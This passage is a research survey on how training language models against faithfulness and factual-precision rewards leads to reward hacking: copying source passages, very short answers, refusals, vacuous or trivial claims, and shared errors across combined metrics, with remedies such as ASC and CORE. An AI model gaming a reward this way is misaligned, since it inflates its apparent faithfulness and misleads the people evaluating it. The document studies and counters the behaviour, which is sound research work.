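To measure copying, Pham and colleagues looked for runs of at least five words that also occur in the passages. The *copy share* of a text is the fraction of its words in such runs. A sentence counts as copied if its copy share is at least one half, and as authored otherwise.

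Suppose an answer has n_c copied sentences and n_a authored ones, and the checker accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones. Then:

> R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) / n

With ρ = n_c/n as the share of copied sentences, this becomes:

> R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, R rises with ρ even when s_a stays the same.

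ASQA is a collection of ambiguous factual questions that call for long answers. In answers to these questions from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, the checker rejected 15.3% of the authored sentences and 4.2% of the copied ones, so s_a is about 0.85 and s_c is about 0.96. If four sentences in ten are copied, the reward is 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.894. If training raises that to eight in ten, the reward is 0.938. The checker would still reject 15% of the authored sentences, but the overall share of unsupported sentences would fall from 10.6% to 6.2%, which would look like a substantial gain in faithfulness.

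The gap also appears when people do the checking. In RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, people marked unsupported parts in 12.2% of the authored sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones, across 131,087 sentences. Even a perfect checker would therefore reward copying, so a more accurate checker can't solve the problem.

Selecting answers by this reward also increases copying, even without training. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-reward answer out of eight, the copy share rose for all four models they studied on all four question sets. Best-of-n selection with this reward therefore needs the same scrutiny as training.

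### Four shortcuts

The main experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each question. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average of the eight rewards and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the answer's *advantage*, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of every word in that answer.

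Besides copying, the researchers tracked three shortcuts: short answers, refusals and vacuous sentences. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it when given the question instead of the passages. For example, "The bridge will reopen" would be a vacuous response to "When will the Harbour Street bridge reopen?"

These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA. Exact match is the share of the correct short answers that appear in the model's text. The vacuous column gives the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous. All figures except length are percentages.

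| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
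| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 59.7 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14, mostly in the first quarter of training, and contained far fewer of the correct short answers. The model wrote no sentences of its own in 81% of its answers.

Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut. After plain GRPO, its reward was 99.8%, its copy share only 4.6% and its exact match 0.5%. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." A second, smaller MiniCheck model, not used in training, classified 99.8% of Llama's authored sentences as supported, up from 83.0% before training. A held-out score doesn't reveal this shortcut, because the sentences really are supported.

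The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. Pham and colleagues tested only GRPO's usual penalty weight, 0.04. They argue that a heavier penalty would reduce the reward gain along with the shortcuts, since it does not distinguish better answers from shortcuts.

The copy penalty subtracted 0.071 times the answer's copy share from its reward. The weight was chosen so that a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself. The penalty discourages copying but not refusing. An answer with 90% of its sentences supported and a copy share of 40% earns 0.90 − 0.071 × 0.4 = 0.872, while a one-sentence refusal earns 1 if the checker accepts it. The checker evidently accepted most refusals, because the average reward was 92.0% even though the model declined 64.5% of the questions.

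DPO also increased copying. In the last row of the table, the two answers in each training pair differed by at most two percentage points in copy share and at most one sentence in length, but the copy share still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%. Matching the pairs made the increase considerably smaller, but a preference for better-supported answers was enough to make the model copy more. One possible reason is that the checker also accepts authored sentences more often when they stay close to the source. In answers from Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, it accepted 74.8% of the third of authored sentences least similar to the passages, and 91.4% of the most similar third.

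GRPO worsens the problem by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Training can therefore make copied sentences more likely if they appear in high-reward answers, and sound authored sentences less likely if they appear in low-reward ones. Pham and colleagues checked how often this happens in answers from the untrained models. They call a sentence *grounded* if it is authored, supported and not vacuous. Excluding answers with exactly average reward, GRPO would have made 75.5% of grounded sentences more likely, but also 72.0% of copied sentences and 58.8% of vacuous ones. It does discourage unsupported authored sentences, and would have made only 20.7% of them more likely.

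### Crediting only the sentences a model writes itself

The proposed remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes what earns a reward and what each reward is compared with. For every sentence in the eight answers to a question, the program works as follows:

1. Copy test: if at least half of the sentence's words lie in copied runs, it earns 0.
2. Vacuity test: if the checker accepts the sentence from the question alone, it earns 0.
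3. Support: the checker reads the passages and returns a probability p. The sentence earns 0 if p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 1 − log p / log 0.5.
4. Comparison: the program subtracts the average credit of all the sentences in the eight answers and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the sentence's own advantage.

The formula in the third step gives 0.26 for p = 0.6, 0.68 for p = 0.8 and 1 for p = 1. A sentence that the checker rates as almost certainly supported therefore scores much higher than one that barely passes, whereas R counts both equally.

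Pham and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers of three sentences each. The first has two grounded sentences and a copied one, so R is 1. The second has two grounded sentences and an unsupported one, so R is 2/3. If the checker is certain about every sentence, the advantages are:

| Sentences | Advantage under GRPO | Credit under ASC | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, two grounded | +1.00 | 1 | +0.71 |
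| First answer, one copied | +1.00 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Second answer, two grounded | −1.00 | 1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, one unsupported | −1.00 | 0 | −1.41 |

GRPO promotes the copied sentence and demotes two grounded ones, while ASC treats all four grounded sentences alike. ASC always gives a sentence that fails a test the lowest advantage in its group, and this advantage is negative whenever any sentence in the group earns credit.

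Removing the unsupported sentence from the second answer would raise its R from 2/3 to 1, which would also raise the GRPO advantage for the rest of the answer. Under ASC, the remaining sentences would keep the same credit. ASC also gives the marker that ends an answer an advantage of zero, so it does not directly encourage the model to stop early.

The method needs no extra model and no human-written answers. The only checking it adds is one more call to the checker for each authored sentence.

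### Results on four models and five sets of questions

Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models (4 and 9 billion parameters) and two Llama models (3 and 8 billion) on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested each model on new questions from those two sources and from ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, which makes 20 combinations of model and test set. A different model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence, and the smaller MiniCheck model counted the supported ones.

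They compared ASC with GRPO plus a KL penalty, with the copy penalty, and with a "sentence reward". Like ASC, the sentence reward compares sentences with one another, but it gives every supported sentence a credit of 1 and has no copy or vacuity test. ASC and the sentence reward used the same KL penalty. The table shows averages over the five test sets for two of the models. The authored error rate is the share of authored sentences that Gemma labelled unsupported.

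| | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous | Refusals | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% | 97 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% | 83 |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% | 29 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% | 92 |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% | 109 |
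| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 17.9% | 1.06 | 38.0% | 24.2% | 4.7% | 50 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 12.5% | 1.10 | 41.3% | 25.5% | 4.0% | 49 |
| Copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.41 | 15.5% | 29.6% | 7.0% | 40 |
| Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.04 | 42.6% | 23.0% | 4.0% | 50 |
| ASC | 10.9% | 1.57 | 24.8% | 13.7% | 0.7% | 55 |

Across the 20 combinations, ASC lowered the authored error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. The error rate fell slightly more on the three test sets not used in training than on the other two. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the number of unsupported authored sentences per answer also fell, so the lower error rate there was not just the result of adding supported sentences.

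However, ASC did not have the lowest average error rate on any of the four models. Pham and colleagues rank it first because they exclude every result they count as a shortcut, meaning that the method raised the copy share, vacuous share or refusal rate by more than 3 percentage points, or cut length by more than 15%. Under that rule, ASC had the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. With a margin of 10 points instead of 3, the number drops to 8, mostly because the sentence reward, which had a median increase in copying of only 3.8 points, is no longer excluded.

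The stronger argument for ASC is that it combines a low error rate with more content. In 19 of the 20 combinations, no other method had both a lower authored error rate and at least as many supported authored sentences. The exception was the copy penalty for the smallest model on ASQA, whose answers were half as long.

#### Human annotators and whole answers

For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two annotators checked one authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the ASC version's. This confirms that ASC reduced errors, but the relative reduction was about 25%, compared with 38% by Gemma's verdicts for the same model and test set.

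The annotators also compared whole answers. They preferred ASC's answer to the untrained model's in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, with 41 ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. They preferred ASC to GRPO with a KL penalty by 28 to 14, a split less likely to occur by chance.

Two language models, Gemma and Mistral-Small-3.2, compared many more pairs of answers. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the untrained model's, with a tie counting as half a win. Coverage is the share of the reference answers' key points that a method's answers conveyed, on the three test sets that have references.

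| | Training reward | Win rate, Gemma | Win rate, Mistral | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 83.5% | – | – | 45.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.7% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| Copy penalty | 90.2% | 34.8% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Sentence reward | 92.2% | 49.5% | 48.0% | 45.1% |
| ASC | 90.6% | 51.0% | 49.1% | 46.8% |

The method with the highest reward produced clearly worse answers than the untrained model. ASC avoided this decline and had a lower error rate, but the judges didn't prefer its answers overall. The sentence reward came close to ASC on these measures, so much of the benefit to whole answers may come from scoring sentences separately.

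When Qwen3.5-9B was trained with ASC but without the copy test, its average copy share was 33.3%, higher than before training, compared with 22.2% under full ASC. Without the vacuity test, the authored error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Giving each sentence the advantage of its whole answer produced slightly more supported sentences but raised the error rate on four of the five test sets.

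#### Limits of the method

The copy test compares words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. A model could learn to change just enough words to pass. Pham and colleagues looked for this and did not find it. After ASC training, 9.2% of authored sentences had a copy share just below the threshold, compared with 11.3% before. A more capable model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to do this.

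ASC also discourages correct refusals. Gemma classified the passages as lacking the answer in 85.4% of the cases where the untrained models refused. The ASC models answered most of these questions anyway. In 181 such cases, their answers had a win rate of only 32.3% against the refusals.

The credit does not measure relevance. When asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, Qwen3.5-4B trained with ASC covered state and federal tax correctly, then added a sentence about choosing between a single payout and annual instalments. That sentence has nothing to do with tax, but it can earn full credit because the passage supports it and the question alone does not.

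The largest model in the experiments had 9 billion parameters, and each of the competing methods had only one training run per model. The reward and ASC's tests depend on the same checker, so its errors affect both.

### Training models to copy more

Copying can be useful, since a lawyer or doctor may want the exact words of a source, and anyone can verify a quotation by finding it in the passage. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, therefore trained models to copy more. They started from the same pattern in RAGTruth, where models that copied more made fewer unsupported statements.

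Three kinds of prompt produced the copied answers. The first had the model select relevant sentences and put them in order. The second also allowed short linking phrases. The third had one model write an answer and another criticise its copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency over several rounds. Filters then removed candidates that did poorly on MiniCheck, AlignScore, copying, relevance or fluency, and a language model ranked the rest. DPO trained the generator to prefer the best copied answer to the others. The whole procedure used only 365 questions.

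On FaithEval, whose passages contradict well-known scientific facts, the trained version of Llama-3-8B chose the answer given in the passage 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method. This gain was measured against fixed correct answers, not with a faithfulness score. But 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval, though not from the part used for testing. Long and colleagues had also added the correct answer to the end of each preferred text when they knew it, and wrong answers to the other copied texts. Without this step, accuracy on another dataset often fell almost to the untrained model's level. Removing the copied answers from the training data also lowered accuracy, so copying helped, but it wasn't the only cause of the improvement.

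Copying helps most when a passage states the answer outright. On medical questions where experts had readily agreed on the answer, training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 76.8% to 84.6%. Where the experts had first disagreed, it fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. Long and colleagues explain that ambiguous evidence may contain no fragment that settles the question. They also warn that a model that copies will reproduce the errors and biases of its sources.

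Pham and colleagues accept that some applications need quotation, and suggest that the ordinary faithfulness reward is enough for these. Their results make that doubtful. Plain GRPO taught Qwen3.5-9B to copy, but the resulting 14-word answers contained far fewer of the correct facts. A useful quoting system has to choose the right passage, which the share of supported sentences doesn't measure. Long and colleagues selected for relevance as well as copying, which may be why their models avoided this collapse.

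### Brief, irrelevant and trivial claims

Similar shortcuts appear when the reward is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true according to an encyclopedia or a web search. Factual precision measures correctness about the world rather than faithfulness to given passages, but the reward has the same form. An answer that makes only one claim gets the maximum score if that claim is true, which is much easier than getting fifty claims right.

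In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, answers became less detailed after the first training stage. Xilun Chen and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write ten answers to each question and trained it on the one with the highest precision. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

Rewarding detail as well can lead to irrelevance. In an early experiment, someone asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers therefore designed a reward with three parts, where T is the number of claims in an answer and F the number that a web search supports:

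> reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

They then trained the model with GRPO, using different weights. For the win rate in the last column, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The judge during training was the original Llama model.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
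|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

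Surprisingly, the precision reward on its own didn't make the answers less detailed, possibly because of its formula. Adding 1 to T prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers: one true claim earns 0.5, nine earn 0.9 and 49 earn 0.98. Pham and colleagues used the share of supported sentences without this correction, and their models' answers shrank to a sentence or less.

Chen and colleagues' main model has a detail weight of zero. A small detail weight added about four supported claims per answer but lowered the win rate by 2.6 points. A larger weight brought back the irrelevant facts. These measurements are all automatic, because having people check long answers would have cost about $4 per answer.

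*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same drift towards short, uninformative answers and tests two corrections. One rewarded the model when a judge rated its answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge kept rating the short answers higher because the original model's long ones contained so many errors. The other rewarded the model based on the ratio of claims in its answer to claims in the original model's answer, and this made the answers longer. Counting claims may therefore restore detail more dependably than asking a judge to ignore accuracy, but it rewards trivial claims too.

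Trivial claims can inflate precision too. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect score by stating ten times that he is human. They trained models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts and scored them with FActScore, which splits a text into small claims and checks each one against Wikipedia.

Their remedy, CORE, selects which claims to count before the check. It first removes duplicates by never selecting two claims if one implies the other. It also weights each claim by how surprising it is, given generic statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists":

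> weight of a claim = the smallest value of −log P(claim | generic statement), over all the generic statements

A claim that follows from a generic statement has a weight near zero, and CORE leaves it out. From the remaining claims, it chooses the set with the highest total weight. The table shows the effect on biographies:

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
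| Mistral-7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without CORE, GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored far above Mistral's ordinary biographies. Jiang and colleagues also replaced about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies with false ones, then added filler. With enough filler, the falsified biographies had higher FActScores than the originals, but never when CORE was used.

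CORE and ASC's vacuity test both give no credit for empty statements. To identify them, CORE compares a claim with what is true of almost any subject, while the vacuity test compares a sentence with the question. Neither penalises missing content, so an answer with one informative, true claim still scores 100% with CORE. Jiang and colleagues tested CORE as a measure, not as a training reward, and a generator optimised against it might still learn to write a single safe but unusual fact.

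## Combining several imperfect scores

A text that exploits a flaw in one faithfulness score may still do badly on another, so many developers optimise several scores together. This helps more when the scores make different mistakes.

Faithfulness metrics differ to some extent in which errors they detect. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) reports that SummaC was good at detecting wrong names and content from outside the article. BARTScore, which is based on the probability that BART assigns to a summary given its source, was poor at detecting wrong names but better at detecting faulty links between sentences. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023) concludes that how well a new metric complements existing ones matters more than how well it performs alone.

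### Independent and shared errors

Suppose two scores, A and B, rate three summaries of one article. The first rewords the article correctly, the second gives a wrong date, and the third copies long passages but gets a name wrong.

| Summary | True faithfulness | A, separate errors | B, separate errors | Mean, separate errors | A, B and their mean, shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
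| Wrong date | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Copied | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

When the errors are separate, A rates the wrong-date summary 0.35 too high and B rates the copied one 0.25 too high. Either score alone would select a faulty summary, but the mean selects the reworded one because averaging halves each error. In the last column, both scores rate the copied summary 0.25 too high. Averaging does not reduce this shared error, so the mean selects the copied summary.

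For J scores whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the general rule is:

> variance of the averaged error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

The straight-line model of selection estimates how this affects re-ranking. Suppose that, among the candidates for one document, each score has a correlation of 0.3 with quality and errors unrelated to quality. The last column gives the rise in quality from best-of-8, in standard deviations.

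| Scores averaged | Correlation between errors | Correlation of the average with quality | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

If half of the error variance is shared, even an unlimited number of scores is worth no more than two scores with independent errors.

Agreement between scores can't show that they are right, because they may share an error. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that nobody can identify a shared error from the scores alone. In the example, A and B would return the same numbers if the copied summary did have a faithfulness of 0.95. Only outside evidence, such as human ratings, can distinguish a shared error from a correct score.

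Some combinations use scores that share errors by construction. For example, Pernes and colleagues used the sum of CTC consistency and CTC relevance for re-ranking, but relevance is itself calculated by multiplying consistency by another term.

### Re-ranking with a composite score

Wan and colleagues re-ranked ten beam-search candidates from BART by a composite of FactCC, DAE, QuestEval and BS-Fact. BS-Fact is BERTScore applied to the source: it measures how closely each token of the summary matches some token of the source. A linear regression on human judgements of faithfulness supplied the weights:

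> composite = 0.29 × FactCC − 0.29 × DAE + 1.97 × BS-Fact + 0.94 × QuestEval − 1.91

DAE has a negative weight because it is an error rate here. On separate human ratings, the composite correlated with faithfulness at 0.37, compared with 0.30 for BS-Fact, the best single score. An untuned average of the four scores reached 0.34, so more of the improvement came from combining the scores than from tuning the weights.

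Wan and colleagues chose a composite because, they write, ranking by one metric often overfits to it and hurts the others. Their results on XSum support the first half of that claim better than the second:

| Selected by | FactCC | DAE (lower is better) | BS-Fact | QuestEval | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 22.97 | 63.49 | 89.45 | 37.05 | 37.11 |
| FactCC | 41.93 | 63.47 | 89.44 | 37.01 | 36.98 |
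| DAE | 23.27 | 50.82 | 89.54 | 37.28 | 36.94 |
| BS-Fact | 22.10 | 56.33 | 90.15 | 37.98 | 36.46 |
| QuestEval | 23.07 | 60.35 | 89.61 | 41.17 | 36.36 |
| Composite | 40.11 | 51.48 | 89.79 | 40.10 | 36.42 |

Selecting by FactCC almost doubled FactCC and changed the other three faithfulness scores by at most 0.04 points. The largest falls in any faithfulness score were both in FactCC, by 0.87 points on XSum after selection by BS-Fact and by 1.42 points on CNN/DailyMail after selection by QuestEval. Gains in one score therefore usually transferred little or not at all to the others, with BS-Fact's effect on DAE as the main exception. If two scores both tracked faithfulness well among an article's candidates, they would rise together, so FactCC, the other scores, or both must have tracked it poorly among these candidates.

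The composite row looks much better, but the composite includes all four scores, so none of them is independent evidence. The row shows only that some candidates did well on several scores at once.

The weights are also a poor guide to which score has the most influence, because influence depends on the weight multiplied by how much the score varies among candidates. Multiplying each weight by the change in the published averages shows that FactCC accounts for about 41% of the composite's rise on XSum, DAE for 29% and QuestEval for 24%. BS-Fact has by far the largest weight but accounts for only 6%. Durmus and colleagues found that FactCC and DAE correlate more strongly with copying than with human ratings, so this composite could still favour copied text even though it combines four metrics.

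#### Lookahead and human ratings

Lookahead, which scores possible completions while the summary is being written, used only BS-Fact. FactCC, DAE and QuestEval therefore did not score completions, but they were not completely held out, because Wan and colleagues set the strength of the guidance by the average of all their automatic measures on development data. For XSum, they chose the highest strength they tried.

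People rated summaries of 200 articles from each dataset. The faithfulness column below gives the share of summaries that at least two of three annotators judged free of factual errors. For informativeness, annotators picked the best and worst of five systems' summaries, and each system's score is the percentage of times it was picked as best minus the percentage of times it was picked as worst.

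| | FactCC | DAE | QuestEval | ROUGE-L | People: faithful | People: informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum: beam search | 22.97 | 63.49 | 37.05 | 37.11 | 43.5% | 1.8 |
| XSum: composite re-ranking | 40.11 | 51.48 | 40.10 | 36.42 | 49.5% | 1.0 |
| XSum: lookahead | 23.38 | 50.04 | 39.24 | 35.27 | 56.5% | 17.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail: beam search | 84.23 | 3.30 | 60.03 | 29.99 | 98.0% | 8.5 |
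| CNN/DailyMail: composite re-ranking | 90.27 | 1.92 | 62.57 | 30.08 | 98.5% | −2.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail: lookahead | 86.10 | 1.68 | 61.80 | 28.66 | 98.5% | 31.0 |

On XSum, lookahead with one score produced a larger gain in human faithfulness ratings than re-ranking with four. This may be because lookahead can find summaries that are missing from the ten candidates, so it doesn't show that one score is the better target. The re-ranking experiment doesn't show that combining scores improved faithfulness, because nobody rated the summaries selected by single scores. The composite's gain of six points is fairly uncertain, since each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points. CNN/DailyMail had almost no room for improvement.

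The annotators found lookahead's summaries the most informative on both datasets, although these summaries had the lowest ROUGE-L. Agreement between annotators was low on this question, but the differences were large. A fall in ROUGE-L does not necessarily mean that a summary has lost important content.

Lookahead did increase copying. Relative to beam search on the 200 XSum articles, MINT, a measure of abstractiveness, fell by 7%, while the share of faithful summaries rose by 30%. These percentages are on unrelated scales, and a little more copying might remove many errors, so the larger one isn't enough to show that copying can't explain the gain, although Wan and colleagues take it as a sign of this. When they added MINT to the lookahead target with a weight of 0.25, the summaries became more abstractive and only slightly less faithful, so extra copying probably explains only part of the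 gain.

They also optimised much harder against one score, BS-Fact, by repeatedly training models on summaries selected using it. Compared with ordinary word-by-word decoding, five rounds raised BS-Fact from 89.28 to 91.11 and QuestEval from 36.51 to 40.39, and cut DAE errors from 65.35 to 45.85. ROUGE-L fell from 36.16 to 33.60. The automatic faithfulness scores showed no sign of a turning point, but without human ratings or measurements of copying for these models, it is unclear how much of the improvement was real.

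### Training only on pairs where two scores agree

Ye and colleagues avoided weights. For DPO, they kept only the pairs of summaries on which SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv agreed. SBERTScore represents sentences as vectors, finds the most similar source sentence for each summary sentence, and averages the similarities.

The filter removed between 27% and 37% of pairs. How much it improves the labels depends on whether the scores make the same mistakes. If each score is right on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs, and 84% of the labels on those pairs are correct. If they make all the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, and only 70% of the labels are correct.

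For BART on XSum, the two scores agreed on about 71% of pairs. They could agree that often if both were fairly accurate with independent errors, or if both were weaker with shared errors, and Ye and colleagues had no human labels to distinguish these cases. Shared errors are likely because both scores compare single summary sentences with single source sentences. Ramprasad and Wallace found that SummaC-Conv barely responded to real corrections but rose when they added an irrelevant source sentence.

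The table shows results before and after training. TL;DR is a collection of Reddit posts. BART and GPT-J had already been trained on human-written summaries, while Llama and DeepSeek started as general-purpose models. The last column shows the results of GPT-4o-mini's comparison of summaries of 500 documents for overall quality.

| | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
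| XSum: BART | 61.9 → 86.6 | 65.7 → 83.3 | 36.4 → 33.9 | 51.4% |
| XSum: GPT-J, 6 billion | 59.7 → 75.8 | 62.4 → 80.6 | 25.0 → 22.3 | 44.2% |
| XSum: Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 86.1 → 88.7 | 75.1 → 77.4 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 42.0% |
| XSum: DeepSeek-R1, 7-billion version | 82.5 → 83.2 | 75.9 → 80.5 | 14.8 → 14.0 | 39.0% |
| TL;DR: BART | 84.9 → 94.2 | 43.2 → 65.6 | 25.8 → 22.4 | 47.2% |
| TL;DR: GPT-J | 89.6 → 93.8 | 30.9 → 46.0 | 26.8 → 22.3 | 46.8% |
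| TL;DR: Llama 3.2 | 91.4 → 93.5 | 73.7 → 84.1 | 15.6 → 15.1 | 43.4% |
| TL;DR: DeepSeek-R1 | 89.1 → 90.9 | 66.7 → 75.8 | 15.8 → 15.1 | 40.8% |

Training used neither AlignScore nor FactCC, and both scores rose for every model. BART on XSum gained most, ending with a slightly higher AlignScore than the untrained Llama. But AlignScore, like the training scores, compares each summary sentence with separate parts of the source, so it is closely related to them. Ye and colleagues do not report human ratings or how much the summaries copied from the source.

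Combining the scores did help, at least as measured by AlignScore. These results come from pairs made of beam search's two most probable summaries:

| | Starting model | SBERTScore only | SummaC only | Both, all pairs | Both, agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum: BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| XSum: GPT-J | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| XSum: Llama 3.2 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
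| TL;DR: BART | 84.9 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| TL;DR: GPT-J | 89.6 | 92.9 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 93.7 |
| TL;DR: DeepSeek-R1 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 90.9 |

Ye and colleagues tested 16 combinations of dataset, model and pairing method. Training only on pairs where the two scores agreed beat training on the better single score in 15 combinations, but it beat training on both scores without this filter in only 11. Four of the five exceptions to the second result involved BART and GPT-J on TL;DR, where the filter may have removed useful examples more often than wrong labels.

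Similar wording within a pair mattered too. For BART on XSum, pairing the best beam-search summary with the second-best gave an AlignScore of 86.6, while pairing it with a random sample gave 72.0. But similar wording doesn't remove the incentive to copy. Pham and colleagues found that DPO increased copying even with pairs matched for copy share.

#### Lower ROUGE and lower overall preference

Ye and colleagues accept the loss of ROUGE-L because the gain in factuality is large and some human-written references contain hallucinations. This defence is reasonable for XSum, since most of its references contain unsupported details.

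The removal of hallucinations is less convincing as a full explanation of the loss in ROUGE-L, because ROUGE-L should then fall most where faithfulness improves most. BART on XSum lost 2.5 points while its AlignScore rose by 24.7, but GPT-J on TL;DR lost 4.5 points while its AlignScore rose by only 4.2. Another cause may be that BART and GPT-J moved away from the reference style they had learned. Llama and DeepSeek, which were not trained on the references, lost less than a point. A direct test would compute ROUGE only on references that people have judged faithful. A similar fall there would point to lost content or a change of style.

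The overall comparisons suggest the trained models did lose content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the starting model's summaries in seven of the eight settings. The two TL;DR results closest to 50% could be due to chance, as could BART's narrow win on XSum, but the other five are clear losses. This was despite a prompt that told the judge to choose the more faithful summary if neither was good. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the preferred summaries had more detail. Ye and colleagues accept that their models omit details to avoid errors, but argue that some of those details were unnecessary. That is plausible for a one-sentence summary, but people would need to check it.

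### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines several models trained for the same purpose. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the members need to be. They pretrained five versions of T5 from scratch, varying only the random seed, and then trained each version five times as a reward model, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

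All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about which of many candidates was best. Among the largest models, two with different pretraining chose the same one of 16 Reddit summaries only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two that shared their pretraining. Ensembles with varied pretraining were also better at choosing from 64 summaries by mean score. Their choice beat ordinary output in 90.0% of cases, against 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which may have inflated all three figures, but a separate language model also rated the ensembles above single models.

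The benefit of ensembles almost disappeared when the reward measured faithfulness. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on entailment data and used them to optimise an XSum summariser, much as Roit and colleagues did. Varying the models' pretraining made little difference. Reinforcement learning made the summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, whether the reward came from any single model or from the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models reward the same simple strategy of writing very little.

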